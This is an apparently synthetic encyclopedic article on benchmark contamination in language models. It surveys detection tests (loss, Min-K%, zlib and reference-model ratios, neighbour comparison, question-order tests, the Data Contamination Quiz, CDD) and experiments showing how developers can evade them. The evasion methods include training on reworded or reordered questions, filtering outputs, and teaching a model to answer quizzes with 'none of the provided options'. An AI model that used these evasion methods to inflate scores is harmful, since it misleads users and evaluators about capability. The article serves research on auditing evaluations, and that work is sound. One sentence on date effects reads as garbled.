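# Gaming of contamination detection in language models

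## Benchmark contamination and what it means to game a test for it

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict and produce more text. Developers and researchers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmark contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. It can raise the model's score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Researchers have therefore built tests to detect it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 50 detection techniques dating up to early 2025.

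Gaming, or evading, a contamination test means training on the benchmark in a way that raises the score without the test detecting the contamination. Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* that the tests of the time did not account for developers who deliberately contaminate a model and hide the contamination.

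### How a benchmark grades a model

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats each benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for an ability of interest. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to answer short word problems, and its metric is exact match, which gives a point only if an answer equals the stored one. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The task is to work out her daily income, and the stored answer is 18.

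Exact matching checks only the final answer, so a model that subtracts seven from sixteen and doubles the result gets the same point as one that merely learned to associate this story with the number 18 during training. Of the benchmarks in the review, 81.3% rely at least partly on exact matching. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the situation to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand.

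A benchmark's questions are a sample from a much larger pool of similar problems, and the score is useful only as an estimate of how the model would do on the rest of the pool. Training on the sample makes that estimate unreliable.

Contamination can happen without bad intent. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) reports that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, was in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

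### What counts as contamination

Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination with a single question as that question appearing in the training data. Contamination with a benchmark means that at least one of its questions appears there, so one leaked question out of a thousand is enough. Because this definition covers everything from one leaked question to all of them, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, instead use the fraction of the benchmark's questions that the training data exposed.

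Testers who can identify the leaked questions can drop them and grade the model on the rest, as several large developers have done. If they know only that some questions leaked, they can still warn that the score isn't comparable with an uncontaminated model's. Dropping the leaked questions can still leave the score inflated, because training on them can also improve accuracy on the others. When Dekoninck and colleagues trained models on five copies of half of each benchmark, accuracy on the other half rose by about 9 percentage points on average.

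A benchmark question that appears once among a vast number of training pages may not change a model's score. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore call contamination *problematic* only when D overlaps with B and a model trained on D scores higher on B than a model trained by the same method on D with the benchmark removed. In one example from their experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset. It answered 55% of the benchmark questions correctly when that dataset left them out, and 93% when it included five verbatim copies of each.

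The definition is good but almost useless to outsiders, because only the developer has the data and money to retrain the model without the benchmark. Everyone else has to infer from indirect signs what the retrained model would have scored, and every test that works from the finished model is an attempt to do so.

Defining contamination as an overlap between D and B is too narrow if read literally, because it covers only exact copies. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, proposed the term "rephrased sample" for a text that keeps the meaning of a test question but changes its wording. In their version of the egg problem, the ducks "produce" eggs and the woman "consumes" three of them. The numbers and the answer stay the same, but a search for shared ten-word runs finds nothing. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026),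 in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, formally define the altered question x′ as one that differs from x on the surface but has the same meaning, logical structure and correct answer. Dekoninck and colleagues count training on such text as contamination because it also raises the score.

Definitions of contamination differ on how far a text can depart from the benchmark's wording and still count. Angulo and colleagues count a borderline case if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure, so they include translated and paraphrased questions. Spiesberger and colleagues also count any training item from which a model could learn enough to solve the test item, even if nobody copied it from the benchmark. When they ran the standard decontamination filters on such pairs of training and test items, no single filter removed more than 6.5%.

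*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) counts training data as contamination only if it leaks a signal about the correct answer to at least one test question. This excludes general practice at the task and also training on the questions alone, which Ravaut and colleagues do count, as "input contamination". The disagreement hardly matters for gaming, since a developer who wants a higher score has every reason to include the answers. A model finding the answers through web search during the test is a separate problem, which no inspection of its training would reveal.

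### Kinds of developer

Dekoninck and colleagues sort developers by how they handle benchmark data. A proactive developer takes effective measures to keep benchmark questions out of training, so that the score is representative. An honest-but-negligent developer does not deliberately add benchmark data but takes no effective precautions against it. A malicious developer deliberately trains on the benchmark to raise the score. An openly malicious developer does only this, while an evasively malicious one also alters the data or the training procedure to make contamination tests miss it.

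Most of the technical reports they reviewed describe no active decontamination. Only three describe removing benchmark text before training, and one of those mentions only a filter for a canary string, a unique marker that a benchmark's creator puts in every document containing its questions. They conclude that most developers are probably negligent, though they admit that the types are not sharply distinct.

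The hardest case for a tester is an adaptive developer, meaning an evasively malicious developer who knows the details of a particular test and trains the model with that test in mind.

These categories depend on the developer's intentions, which are hard to infer from the model. Lan and colleagues note that reworded benchmark questions can also enter training data by accident, through online discussions that restate them or through synthetic text from another model. Routine later training may also obscure evidence of contamination. According to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a brief round of reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) can conceal the signals that most tests rely on. A negligent developer may therefore pass a contamination test without intending to evade it.

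### What a tester can see

Contamination tests differ in how much access to the model they require. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and lets the tester fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built the model, including the training data. Dekoninck and colleagues call access to the training data oracle access, and observe that in practice only developers have it, because they seldom publish the data.

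More access helps, but none of these levels of access is enough to establish for certain whether a model is contaminated. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows about a black-box test in advance can adjust the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Even testers with all the training data will miss reworded questions if they only search for matching strings.

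The tests that work without the training data fall into four families.

A perplexity-based test checks for contamination using the probabilities that the model assigns to benchmark text, so it needs grey-box access. It assumes that training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it.

An output-based test examines the text that the model generates. For example, the tester might give the model the opening of a benchmark question and check whether it completes the question word for word.

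A score-comparison test compares a model's benchmark score with its score on new questions of the same kind. A much lower score on the new questions suggests contamination, provided those questions are no harder.

A training-intervention test changes a model's training and measures the effect. Either the tester fine-tunes the finished model, or the benchmark's creators mark the data before release and later look for traces of the marks in models.

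### Loss, perplexity and error rates in one example

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For example, if the model gives the four tokens of a short question probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8, the losses are 0.69, 2.08, 0.69 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Here it is 4, so the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning the model on this question until every token gets a probability of 0.8 lowers the average loss to 0.22 and the perplexity to 1.25.

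A perplexity-based test treats low perplexity as a sign that the model was trained on a text. Suppose a tester has four members (texts that were in the training data), with perplexities of 1.25, 3, 4 and 5, and 20 non-members. Two of the non-members are stock phrases that any model predicts easily, with perplexities of 1.5 and 2, and the other 18 all have perplexities above 6.

AUROC is the chance that the test ranks a random member as more suspicious than a random non-member. Four members and 20 non-members make 80 pairs. The member at 1.25 ranks above all 20 non-members, and the other three members rank above 18 each, so the member ranks higher in 74 of the 80 pairs. That gives an AUROC of 92.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

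Despite that apparently excellent result, the test catches few members when the tester has to choose a threshold that keeps harmful false accusations rare. If the tester will tolerate wrongly flagging 5% of non-members, which here means one text, the threshold can be no higher than 2. Only the stock phrase, at 1.5, and one member fall below it. The true positive rate at 5% false positives is therefore one in four, or 25%, compared with 5% for guessing.

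Membership inference is the task of deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) found that a simple loss threshold on an image classifier was right 60% of the time on a balanced set of members and non-members, but caught no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Contamination studies often allow a false positive rate of 5%, and even at that rate, rewording the benchmark text brings the tests that Dekoninck and colleagues tried close to guessing.

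Both measures describe how well a method detects contamination in single texts. Shihab and colleagues stress that a weak signal per question can add up over a large benchmark, so a method with an AUROC only slightly above 50% may still be useful for judging whether the benchmark as a whole is contaminated.

### When a developer has gamed a test

A developer successfully games a contamination test when the model scores higher than it would have after the same training without the benchmark, and the test still reports no contamination. Either condition is easy to meet alone, because a clean model should pass the test and an openly malicious developer can raise the score by training on the benchmark without hiding it.

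An experiment on gaming also needs a test that works when nobody is gaming it, which cannot be assumed. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied three leading methods to 25 models and got the right outcome in only 201 of 335 cases, even though no developer was trying to evade detection. One test in the experiments of Dekoninck and colleagues, at its published threshold, flagged none of the models, including those fine-tuned on verbatim copies, so evading it would demonstrate nothing. For the same reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a result limited by the method and the access available, rather than as evidence of clean training data.

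When a contamination test works on models whose developers had nothing to hide, its error rates show how well it catches contamination caused by negligence. They reveal little about how well it would catch a developer who can read the description of the test and adapt the training to pass it.

Computer security researchers have long dealt with this problem. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote about defences against inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err, but their advice also applies to contamination tests. They ask for a threat model, which is an explicit statement of the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Here the adversary is a developer who adapts to the test. The developer wants a higher score and a finding of no contamination, knows everything public about the test, and can change any part of training. Carlini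 and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs' principle, that a defence must hold even when the adversary knows how it works. They call withstanding attacks that ignore the defence "necessary but not sufficient".

The principle does allow a small secret, if the defender can easily replace it and the adversary can't extract it by querying the system. Newly written test questions only partly meet these conditions. The tester can replace them, though this requires writing more. But when a model runs only on its developer's own servers, the tester has to send the questions there to grade it, and they are then no longer secret.

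## How perplexity-based and output-based tests work

Training on a text usually leaves a trace in a model. For example, the model may give the text's exact words a higher probability, or it may produce nearly the same answer every time. Perplexity-based and output-based tests measure such traces, and each test relies on an assumption about what contamination does to a model. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reviews 50 papers on detection and expresses the assumptions as inequalities. A developer trying to evade the tests can use these inequalities as a list of effects to avoid.

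### Loss and Min-K%

The simplest perplexity-based test takes a text x of N tokens and computes the model's average loss on it:

loss(x) = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each term of the sum is the log probability of one token given the tokens before it. If the loss falls below a threshold, the tester classifies the text as part of the training data. An equivalent threshold on perplexity gives the same results.

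The test assumes that a single threshold can separate members from non-members, but stock phrases and other predictable texts already make this difficult. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), which recovered memorised text from the early language model GPT-2, reports that filtering by likelihood alone had poor precision because GPT-2 gave a high likelihood to many samples it had not memorised.

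Perplexity-based tests also assume that training on a benchmark lowers the model's loss on its exact wording. A developer who knows this can teach the model the answers from differently worded text, which may hardly change that loss.

Most tokens in a sentence are easy to predict, and they dilute the average. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a test that leaves them out. Their hypothesis is that a non-member usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, and that a member is less likely to contain any. The test, called Min-K%, averages the log probabilities of only the least likely K% of tokens:

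Min-K%(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over the E least likely tokens of x

E is the number of tokens in that lowest K%. A score close to zero is suspicious because the model assigned fairly high probabilities even to the hardest tokens. Shi and colleagues tried values of K from 10 to 50 on held-out data and chose 20.

In an invented example, a question has ten tokens and K is 20, so the score is the mean log probability of the two least likely tokens. Before any training on the benchmark, the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, for a score of −3.45. After training on the exact text, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4 and the score rises to −0.80. After training on a reworded copy, they are 0.03 and 0.07 and the score is −3.08. A tester who flags every score above −2 catches the exact copy and misses the reworded one, even if the model learned the answer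 both times.

The difference arises because training raises the probability of the exact words in the training text. If ducks "lay" eggs in the benchmark and "produce" them in the copy, training on the copy makes "produce" more likely at that point, while "lay" stays unlikely.

Min-K% also makes mistakes when nobody is trying to evade it. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), the method tends to flag texts made up of common words even when the model was not trained on them, because such texts contain no very unlikely tokens.

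A refinement called Min-K%++ compares each token with the other tokens that could have come at the same point. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the score of a single token as

(log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − μₜ) / σₜ

Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over all possible next tokens, with each token weighted by its own probability. The test then averages the lowest K% of these scores.

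Suppose the actual next token had a probability of 0.05. If the model gave 0.9 to one other token and 0.05 to a third, the score is −3, because the model strongly favored a different token. If it gave 0.5 to one token and 0.05 to each of ten tokens, including the actual one, the score is −1, because many continuations were plausible. Plain Min-K% treats the two cases alike because the actual token has the same probability in both.

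Min-K%++ needs the model's full probability distribution over next tokens. Developers of closed models do not supply this distribution, and withholding it blocks the test. With an open model, the developer can break the same assumption as before, because Min-K%++ still depends on the probabilities of the benchmark's exact words.

### Comparing the loss with a baseline

Another way to correct for easy text is to estimate how predictable it would be for a model that had not trained on it. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* did this with zlib, a standard compression program. The tester compresses the text, counts the bits in the result and divides the model's perplexity by that number:

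zlib score(x) = perplexity(x) / Z(x)

Other versions of the test use loss instead of perplexity. A text that repeats one phrase has low perplexity, but it also compresses to very few bits, so the ratio of its perplexity to its compressed size stays high. A text is suspicious if the model predicts it well but zlib compresses it poorly.

The correction is crude, because zlib saves space mainly where a string repeats. A proverb that appears once in a text compresses poorly, even though any language model can predict it. A developer can evade this test the same way as a plain loss test, by training on reworded questions. This leaves the perplexity of the original questions nearly unchanged, and training cannot affect their compressed size.

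A second language model makes a better baseline, because it has learned which phrases are common. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023) writes the comparison as

perplexity of x under the suspected model / perplexity of x under the reference model

Both models predict a proverb well, so its ratio is near 1. A ratio well below 1 means the suspected model predicts the text better than its general ability would explain.

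Comparing a model with a reference model works only if the reference model did not train on the text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* suggests using either a model with entirely separate training data or a much smaller model trained on the same data, on the theory that it has less capacity to memorise. Both are hard to use for public benchmarks, which circulate so widely that the reference model may be contaminated too. A developer who releases a large and a small model together could also contaminate both, so that a tester who uses the small one as the reference finds little difference.

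Researchers with enough computing power can train their own reference models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) did this at an unusually large scale and found that the resulting test did clearly better than guessing on pretrained models. Outside testers can seldom do the same because, as Shi and colleagues point out, developers often do not disclose what kind of data they trained on, and training even one reference model on comparable data would cost too much.

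*Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) avoids the second model by changing the text instead. The tester replaces some words to create n similar texts, called neighbours, and computes

neighbour score(x) = loss(x) − average loss of the n neighbours

If the model memorised a text, its loss on that text should be much lower than on texts that mean nearly the same. In the paper's experiments, a test based on this comparison outperformed reference-model tests by up to 100% when the tester could train the reference model only on data they could realistically obtain.

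Fu and colleagues object that the gap can appear without contamination, because the replacement words may be rarer than the originals. The test also relies on the neighbours being new to the model. A developer who trains on many wordings of each question lowers the loss on the neighbours as well as on the original, which shrinks the gap.

### The order of the questions

A benchmark usually circulates as a file with its questions in a fixed order, and a model trained on the file may learn that order too. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) based a contamination test on this in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. Despite the title, the test requires grey-box access because it uses the model's log probabilities.

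The test requires the benchmark to be exchangeable, meaning that its questions could have come in any order with equal probability. A model that never trained on the file then has no reason to favour the published order over a shuffled one. In the basic version, the tester joins all the questions into one long text, computes its log probability, and does the same for m random shuffles. The result is a p-value, the chance of getting evidence at least this strong from an uncontaminated model:

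p = (1 + number of shuffles with a higher log probability than the published order) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles is more likely under the model than the published order, the p-value is 0.01. A lower p-value would require more shuffles, each of which takes another pass over the whole benchmark.

Oren and colleagues therefore recommend a version that cuts the benchmark into blocks of neighbouring questions. For each block i the tester computes

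sᵢ = log p(block in published order) − average log p(block in shuffled orders)

and then uses a t-test, a standard check of whether the average of the sᵢ lies further above zero than chance would explain. This can produce very small p-values from a few dozen shuffles per block.

To test the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten sets of benchmark questions, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The three sets inserted once gave p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, which are too high to indicate contamination. Every set inserted ten times or more gave a p-value below one in ten billion. In another experiment, with one to seven copies of each set, detection became reliable at about four copies.

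The test has a proven limit on how often it flags an uncontaminated model, but no guarantee of how often it detects real contamination, as Oren and colleagues acknowledge. They restrict their claims to "benign" contamination, in which a benchmark gets past the filters by accident, and concede that an adversary could hide an encrypted copy of the benchmark in a model's weights, where testers would have almost no chance of finding it.

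A developer can remove the trace this test detects by training on the questions in a different order, without changing their wording. Of all the perplexity-based tests, this one probably protects best against false accusations, but it is probably also the easiest to game.

Even the protection against false accusations depends on exchangeability, which a tester can't verify from the file alone. Oren and colleagues left out 14 of the files in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams, because the test flagged models that could not have trained on them. Fu and colleagues also doubt that exchangeability holds for coding and reasoning benchmarks. Creators of new benchmarks could solve this problem by shuffling their questions before release, as Oren and colleagues recommend.

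### Continuing and recognising benchmark text

Output-based tests also work on models whose developers don't provide probabilities. The most direct one is to give the model the opening of a benchmark item and check whether it continues the item word for word. *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023), by Shahriar Golchin and Mihai Surdeanu, used this test and treated exact copies of individual items as a sign that the whole set had leaked, since developers collect training data in bulk.

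A long exact continuation is hard to explain without contamination, but a failure to continue is only weak evidence against it. Fu and colleagues cite several experiments in which models memorised a text word for word only after repeated exposure. Larger models and longer openings made successful continuation more likely.

A developer can also stop a model from reciting memorised text. Many companies already filter their models' output to avoid reproducing copyrighted material. Such a filter hides contamination too, whether or not the developer intended it to.

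Some related tests give the model only a benchmark's name and ask for its questions. These tests rely on the model having learned to link the name to the questions, which it may not have done if it was trained on the questions without the name.

*Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) gives the model a multiple-choice question instead of asking it to continue a text. One option is the original benchmark item, three are copies in which GPT-4 replaced some words with synonyms, and the fifth is "none of the provided options". The first four options have the same meaning, so the most likely reason for a model to regularly pick the original is that it was trained on it.

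Models tend to favour certain answer letters regardless of what the options contain, so the testers first give them a quiz that contains only reworded copies. On the training set of AG News, a collection of news items, GPT-4 chose A 29 times out of 100, E ("none") 71 times, and never B, C or D. Placing the originals at A would therefore have exaggerated the contamination.

Golchin and Surdeanu placed them at the unpopular letters instead. GPT-4 then picked the original 88 times when it was at B, 80 times at C and 75 times at D. They report the highest of these figures as the maximum level of contamination and calculate a minimum by correcting for chance:

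minimum = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of originals that the model picked, and pₑ is how often it chose the same letter in the first quiz. In this case pₑ is zero, so the minimum is also 88%.

The quiz found far more contamination than verbatim continuation did. Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets. When they quizzed the models on 100 of those items, the models picked out between 70% and 87%. Verbatim continuation found at most 1%. On items that neither model had trained on, the quiz flagged no more than 5%.

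A person wrote each original and GPT-4 wrote the alternatives, so a model might recognise the original by its style. The low figures on new items make this unlikely for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The quiz estimated contamination of up to 95% for GPT-4 on public datasets, but the controlled trial did not include GPT-4, which might be better at recognising its own writing.

Fu and colleagues note that a single quiz question is weak evidence because a model can pick the original by luck. The quiz works by adding up the results of many questions.

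The quiz relies on the model having learned the benchmark's exact wording. Training only on reworded questions gives a model no particular tendency to choose the original wording over a version with synonyms. The quiz format is also public, so a developer could train a model to answer "none of the provided options" whenever it gets such a quiz.

### How alike repeated answers are

Most models choose each token partly at random, so their answers vary somewhat when a user repeats a question. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization or Memorization*, reasoned that memorisation reduces this variation. Even if a model gives each token a probability of 0.95 on average, the chance that two answers share the same 100 tokens in a row is below 1%. Near-identical answers should therefore be rare unless the model has memorised one.

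Their test is called CDD, for contamination detection via output distribution. The tester first records the answer that the model gives when it always chooses the likeliest next token, with no randomness. Then the tester collects many random answers to the same question and measures the edit distance from each to the recorded one. Edit distance is the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The score is called peakedness:

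peakedness(x) = share of random answers within an edit distance of α · l

Here l is the length of the longest random answer, capped at 100 tokens, and Dong and colleagues set α to 0.05. For long answers, this allows a difference of at most five tokens. CDD flags the question if more than 1% of the random answers are that close. With 50 random answers, one near-copy is enough, because it makes up 2% of them.

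Dong and colleagues compared CDD with other tests on 2,224 cases, using open models they had fine-tuned on coding problems or GSM8K with up to 20 exposures to the leaked items. CDD reached an AUROC of 76% on coding and 85% on maths, compared with 49% and 70% for perplexity and 57% and 70% for Min-K%. In their experiments, CDD also worked when the leaked copy had different wording and a different solution, because it compares the model's answers with each other rather than with the stored answer.

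CDD assumes that learning from a benchmark makes a model's answers uniform, which is an assumption a developer could break. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) shows that it does not always hold. After fine-tuning on GSM8K that adjusted only a small set of added weights, contaminated and clean questions both had a peakedness near zero, and CDD could not tell them apart. After fine-tuning of all the weights, average peakedness rose to 0.34 for contaminated questions and stayed at zero for clean ones.

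A low training loss was necessary for CDD to work but not sufficient, because many of the contaminated models had a low loss and still gave varied answers. CDD worked for Dong and colleagues with the same light kind of fine-tuning, so how hard the developer trains on the leaked items probably matters more than the fine-tuning method. A developer who stops training while the answers still vary would pass the test but give up any extra score that further training would have brought.

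CDD produces false positives on benchmarks with short answers. If the answer is a single letter or category, a clean model gives the same one nearly every time, which CDD treats as a sign of contamination. Golchin and Surdeanu report that CDD wrongly flags almost everything on such tasks.

### Accuracy when nobody evades the tests

Shi and colleagues evaluated most of the perplexity-based tests in two settings. In one, the tests had to separate old Wikipedia articles, which the models had probably trained on, from new ones. In the other, Shi and colleagues continued training LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on web text to which they had added 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. They held back another 200 from each as non-members. The table gives the average AUROC.

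| Test | Old and new Wikipedia articles | Planted benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|
| Min-K% | 72% | 86% |
| Loss | 67% | 84% |
| Smaller reference model | 66% | not reported |
| zlib | 65% | 68% |
| Neighbours | 65% | 66% |

The zlib and neighbour corrections did much worse than plain loss on planted questions. This is probably because questions from one benchmark are similar in length and difficulty, so the corrections have little to correct for and mostly add noise.

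Results also vary widely around the average from one benchmark to another. Min-K% reached an AUROC of 98% on film reviews from the IMDB dataset but only 74% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Training settings also affect the result. When Shi and colleagues trained the model with smaller weight updates, the AUROC of Min-K% on BoolQ, a reading benchmark, fell from 91% to 64%. An honest-but-negligent developer could use similar settings without knowing that any test exists.

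### Differences in date and style

The Wikipedia results are less informative than they look. Shi and colleagues took members from articles about events before 2017 and non-members from articles that appeared after the start of 2023. This guarantees that the non-members are new to the model, but it also makes the two groups differ in ways unrelated to training. The new articles mention people, organisations and events that no older text mentions, and a model trained in 2022 would assign those names low probability.

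A model that trained on neither group but on plenty of other text from before 2022 might have a perplexity of around 8 on the old articles and 12 on the new ones. A loss test would then separate the groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC near 100%, by detecting when the articles were written, even though none of them were in the training data. In a real experiment, the effects of date and training mix, and the AUROC alone doesn't show how much of the separation comes from training.

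Style and subject have the same effect. Fu and colleagues showed this with Pythia, a family of open models whose training data, the Pile, is public. They took members from one subject area and non-members from another. The AUROC of the loss test was high when the members came from an area that was easy for the model to predict, and low when they came from a difficult one. The result depended on which two areas they paired, and hardly at all on which texts the model had trained on.

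The remedy is to draw members and non-members at random from the same source. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) did so with Pythia and the Pile and found that five common tests were close to guessing in most subject areas, partly because the two groups shared so much text. In the Wikipedia and scientific portions, more than 30% of the seven-word runs in an average non-member also appeared somewhere in the training data. Such a text is technically a non-member, but the model has trained on a good part of it. *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes another perplexity-based test, reports results on both the dated Wikipedia articles and matched samples from the Pile.

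Fu and colleagues got similar results with matched samples of up to 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. They tested loss, Min-K%, a simple check for verbatim memory and a check for reduced variety on the pretraining data of Pythia and of OLMo 2, another open model. The average AUROC of these measures was between 49% and 53% in every subject area. Fu and colleagues suspect that because a model goes through an enormous amount of text only once or twice during pretraining, it learns general patterns and memorises few individual items.

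Results for fine-tuning were mixed. On one medical dataset, the loss test reached 99.4%, with an average perplexity of 1.4 for members and 3.0 for non-members. On another medical dataset that the same model had trained on, it reached only 59%. Even where the loss test was almost perfect, the check for verbatim memory stayed below 50%, so a model's loss can clearly show that it trained on a dataset even when the model shows no verbatim memory of it.

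Fu and colleagues conclude from their own experiments and earlier criticisms that six of the eight assumptions in their review can fail. Nobody had properly checked the other two, which are that a contaminated model can fill in a missing key word and that its score falls when the tester alters the questions.

For gaming, the fine-tuning results matter more than the pretraining results, because a developer who wants a large gain has to make the model learn the questions, for instance by fine-tuning on them. Loss-based tests sometimes detect such training very well if the developer takes no precautions.

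### Testing a whole benchmark at once

In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that membership inference works on language models if the tester combines the weak evidence from many individual documents. They accept that many apparent successes came from shortcuts in the experimental setup, such as differences in date.

LLM Dataset Inference combines several membership scores for each text, then tests whether a suspected set as a whole is more familiar to the model than a comparison set that the model certainly did not train on. The test is reliable only if the two sets match in everything except membership in the training data.

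Zarzecki and colleagues tested this in an audit of three methods, including LLM Dataset Inference. Across the audit, 201 of 335 outcomes were correct. One part used three sizes of OLMo 2, which its developers had trained on the official training questions of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or of DROP, a reading benchmark. With each benchmark's test questions as the comparison set, LLM Dataset Inference correctly flagged GSM8K for all three sizes, but it also wrongly flagged MMLU and DROP for all three.

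Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's training and test questions can differ in difficulty or style even though they seem well matched. A developer who did train on the test questions can therefore dispute any positive result by pointing to some difference between the two sets.

The method also missed real contamination that nobody had tried to hide. Zarzecki and colleagues applied it to seven medical models that had been trained on the training questions of MedQA-USMLE, which come from medical licensing exams. It detected the training in none of them.

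Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, another method in the audit, tries to work without a natural comparison set. A second language model writes imitation texts to serve as non-members. To test the imitations, Zarzecki and colleagues trained a classifier to tell them from real texts without any information from the suspected model, and it reached an AUROC between 79% and 90%. On one set of web pages, adding the membership scores raised the AUROC only from 88% to 90%, so nearly everything the method detected was the difference between real and imitation writing.

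When the second model was trained on far more text, its imitations became almost indistinguishable from the real text, and the number of correct outcomes rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. Most benchmarks, including GSM8K, contain too little text to train a good imitator.

Shihab and colleagues argue that studies of unreliable detection often confuse two separate failures. In the first, the comparison set does not match the suspected set, so a difference between them is not evidence about training. In the second, the sets match well, but the sample is too small to give the test enough statistical power to detect a real effect. Adding questions can fix the second failure, but with a mismatched comparison set it only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

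## Experiments that train on reworded test questions

Outside testers seldom have two well-matched sets of questions, one that a model trained on and one that it did not. An experimenter playing the dishonest developer can easily make them by splitting a benchmark at random and training on one half. Dekoninck and colleagues did this with questions that GPT-4 had reworded, then ran existing contamination tests on the resulting models. The idea of rewording comes from Yang and colleagues, who were worried about a different safeguard, the filters that developers run over their training data.

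### Getting past string filters

Most contamination filters look for shared strings. GPT-3's developers searched for runs of 13 words that also occurred in a benchmark, and GPT-4's searched for runs of 50 characters. To find out how much a model could gain from text that these searches miss, Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the test questions of three benchmarks and trained small open models on the reworded questions.

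Training on reworded test questions raised the score of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU. The score of CodeLlama, a related model for programming, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks on which GPT-4 scored 67.0%. After training on MMLU questions and answer options translated into Chinese, Llama 2 scored 80.9% on the English originals. These figures are close to the most that rewording can achieve, because the models were trained on the whole reworded test set many times.

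To test the filters, Yang and colleagues combined pairs of original and reworded questions with pairs of unrelated ones. A search for shared ten-word runs found none of the reworded MMLU questions. Comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, worked well for algebra and sociology but was less reliable for US history, where even unrelated questions resemble each other. No single similarity threshold suited all subjects.

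"Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples" introduces a filter called the LLM Decontaminator. It uses embeddings only to shortlist similar training texts, then has a strong language model judge whether each one rewords the test question. The filter was accurate on every subject tested. In public training data, it found rewordings of 18.9% of HumanEval in a sample of The Stack, a large collection of code, and of 12.8% in CodeAlpaca, a dataset generated by an OpenAI model. These rewordings may have got there without any intent to cheat.

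String matching remained common afterwards. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the filters disclosed in nine model releases, and every method with a usable description compared strings. The report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a purpose-built tool that matches questions, answers and passages separately. Spiesberger and colleagues ran the tool on training texts that duplicated benchmark problems in substance. It removed 5.8% of the duplicates for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 0.1% for MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks. Combined, all the filters they tried removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

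*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists 197,149 matches that the developers removed from the models' training data. Most were nearly exact copies, and the report warns that the filter will miss paraphrased or translated items.

### Scores after training on half a benchmark

Dekoninck and colleagues studied contamination detection in the finished model rather than in the training data. They fine-tuned five open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, on general instruction data mixed with half of each of four benchmarks: GSM8K, TruthfulQA, part of MMLU, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They included the benchmark questions either verbatim or reworded, and either once or five times. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy of each model without any benchmark questions.

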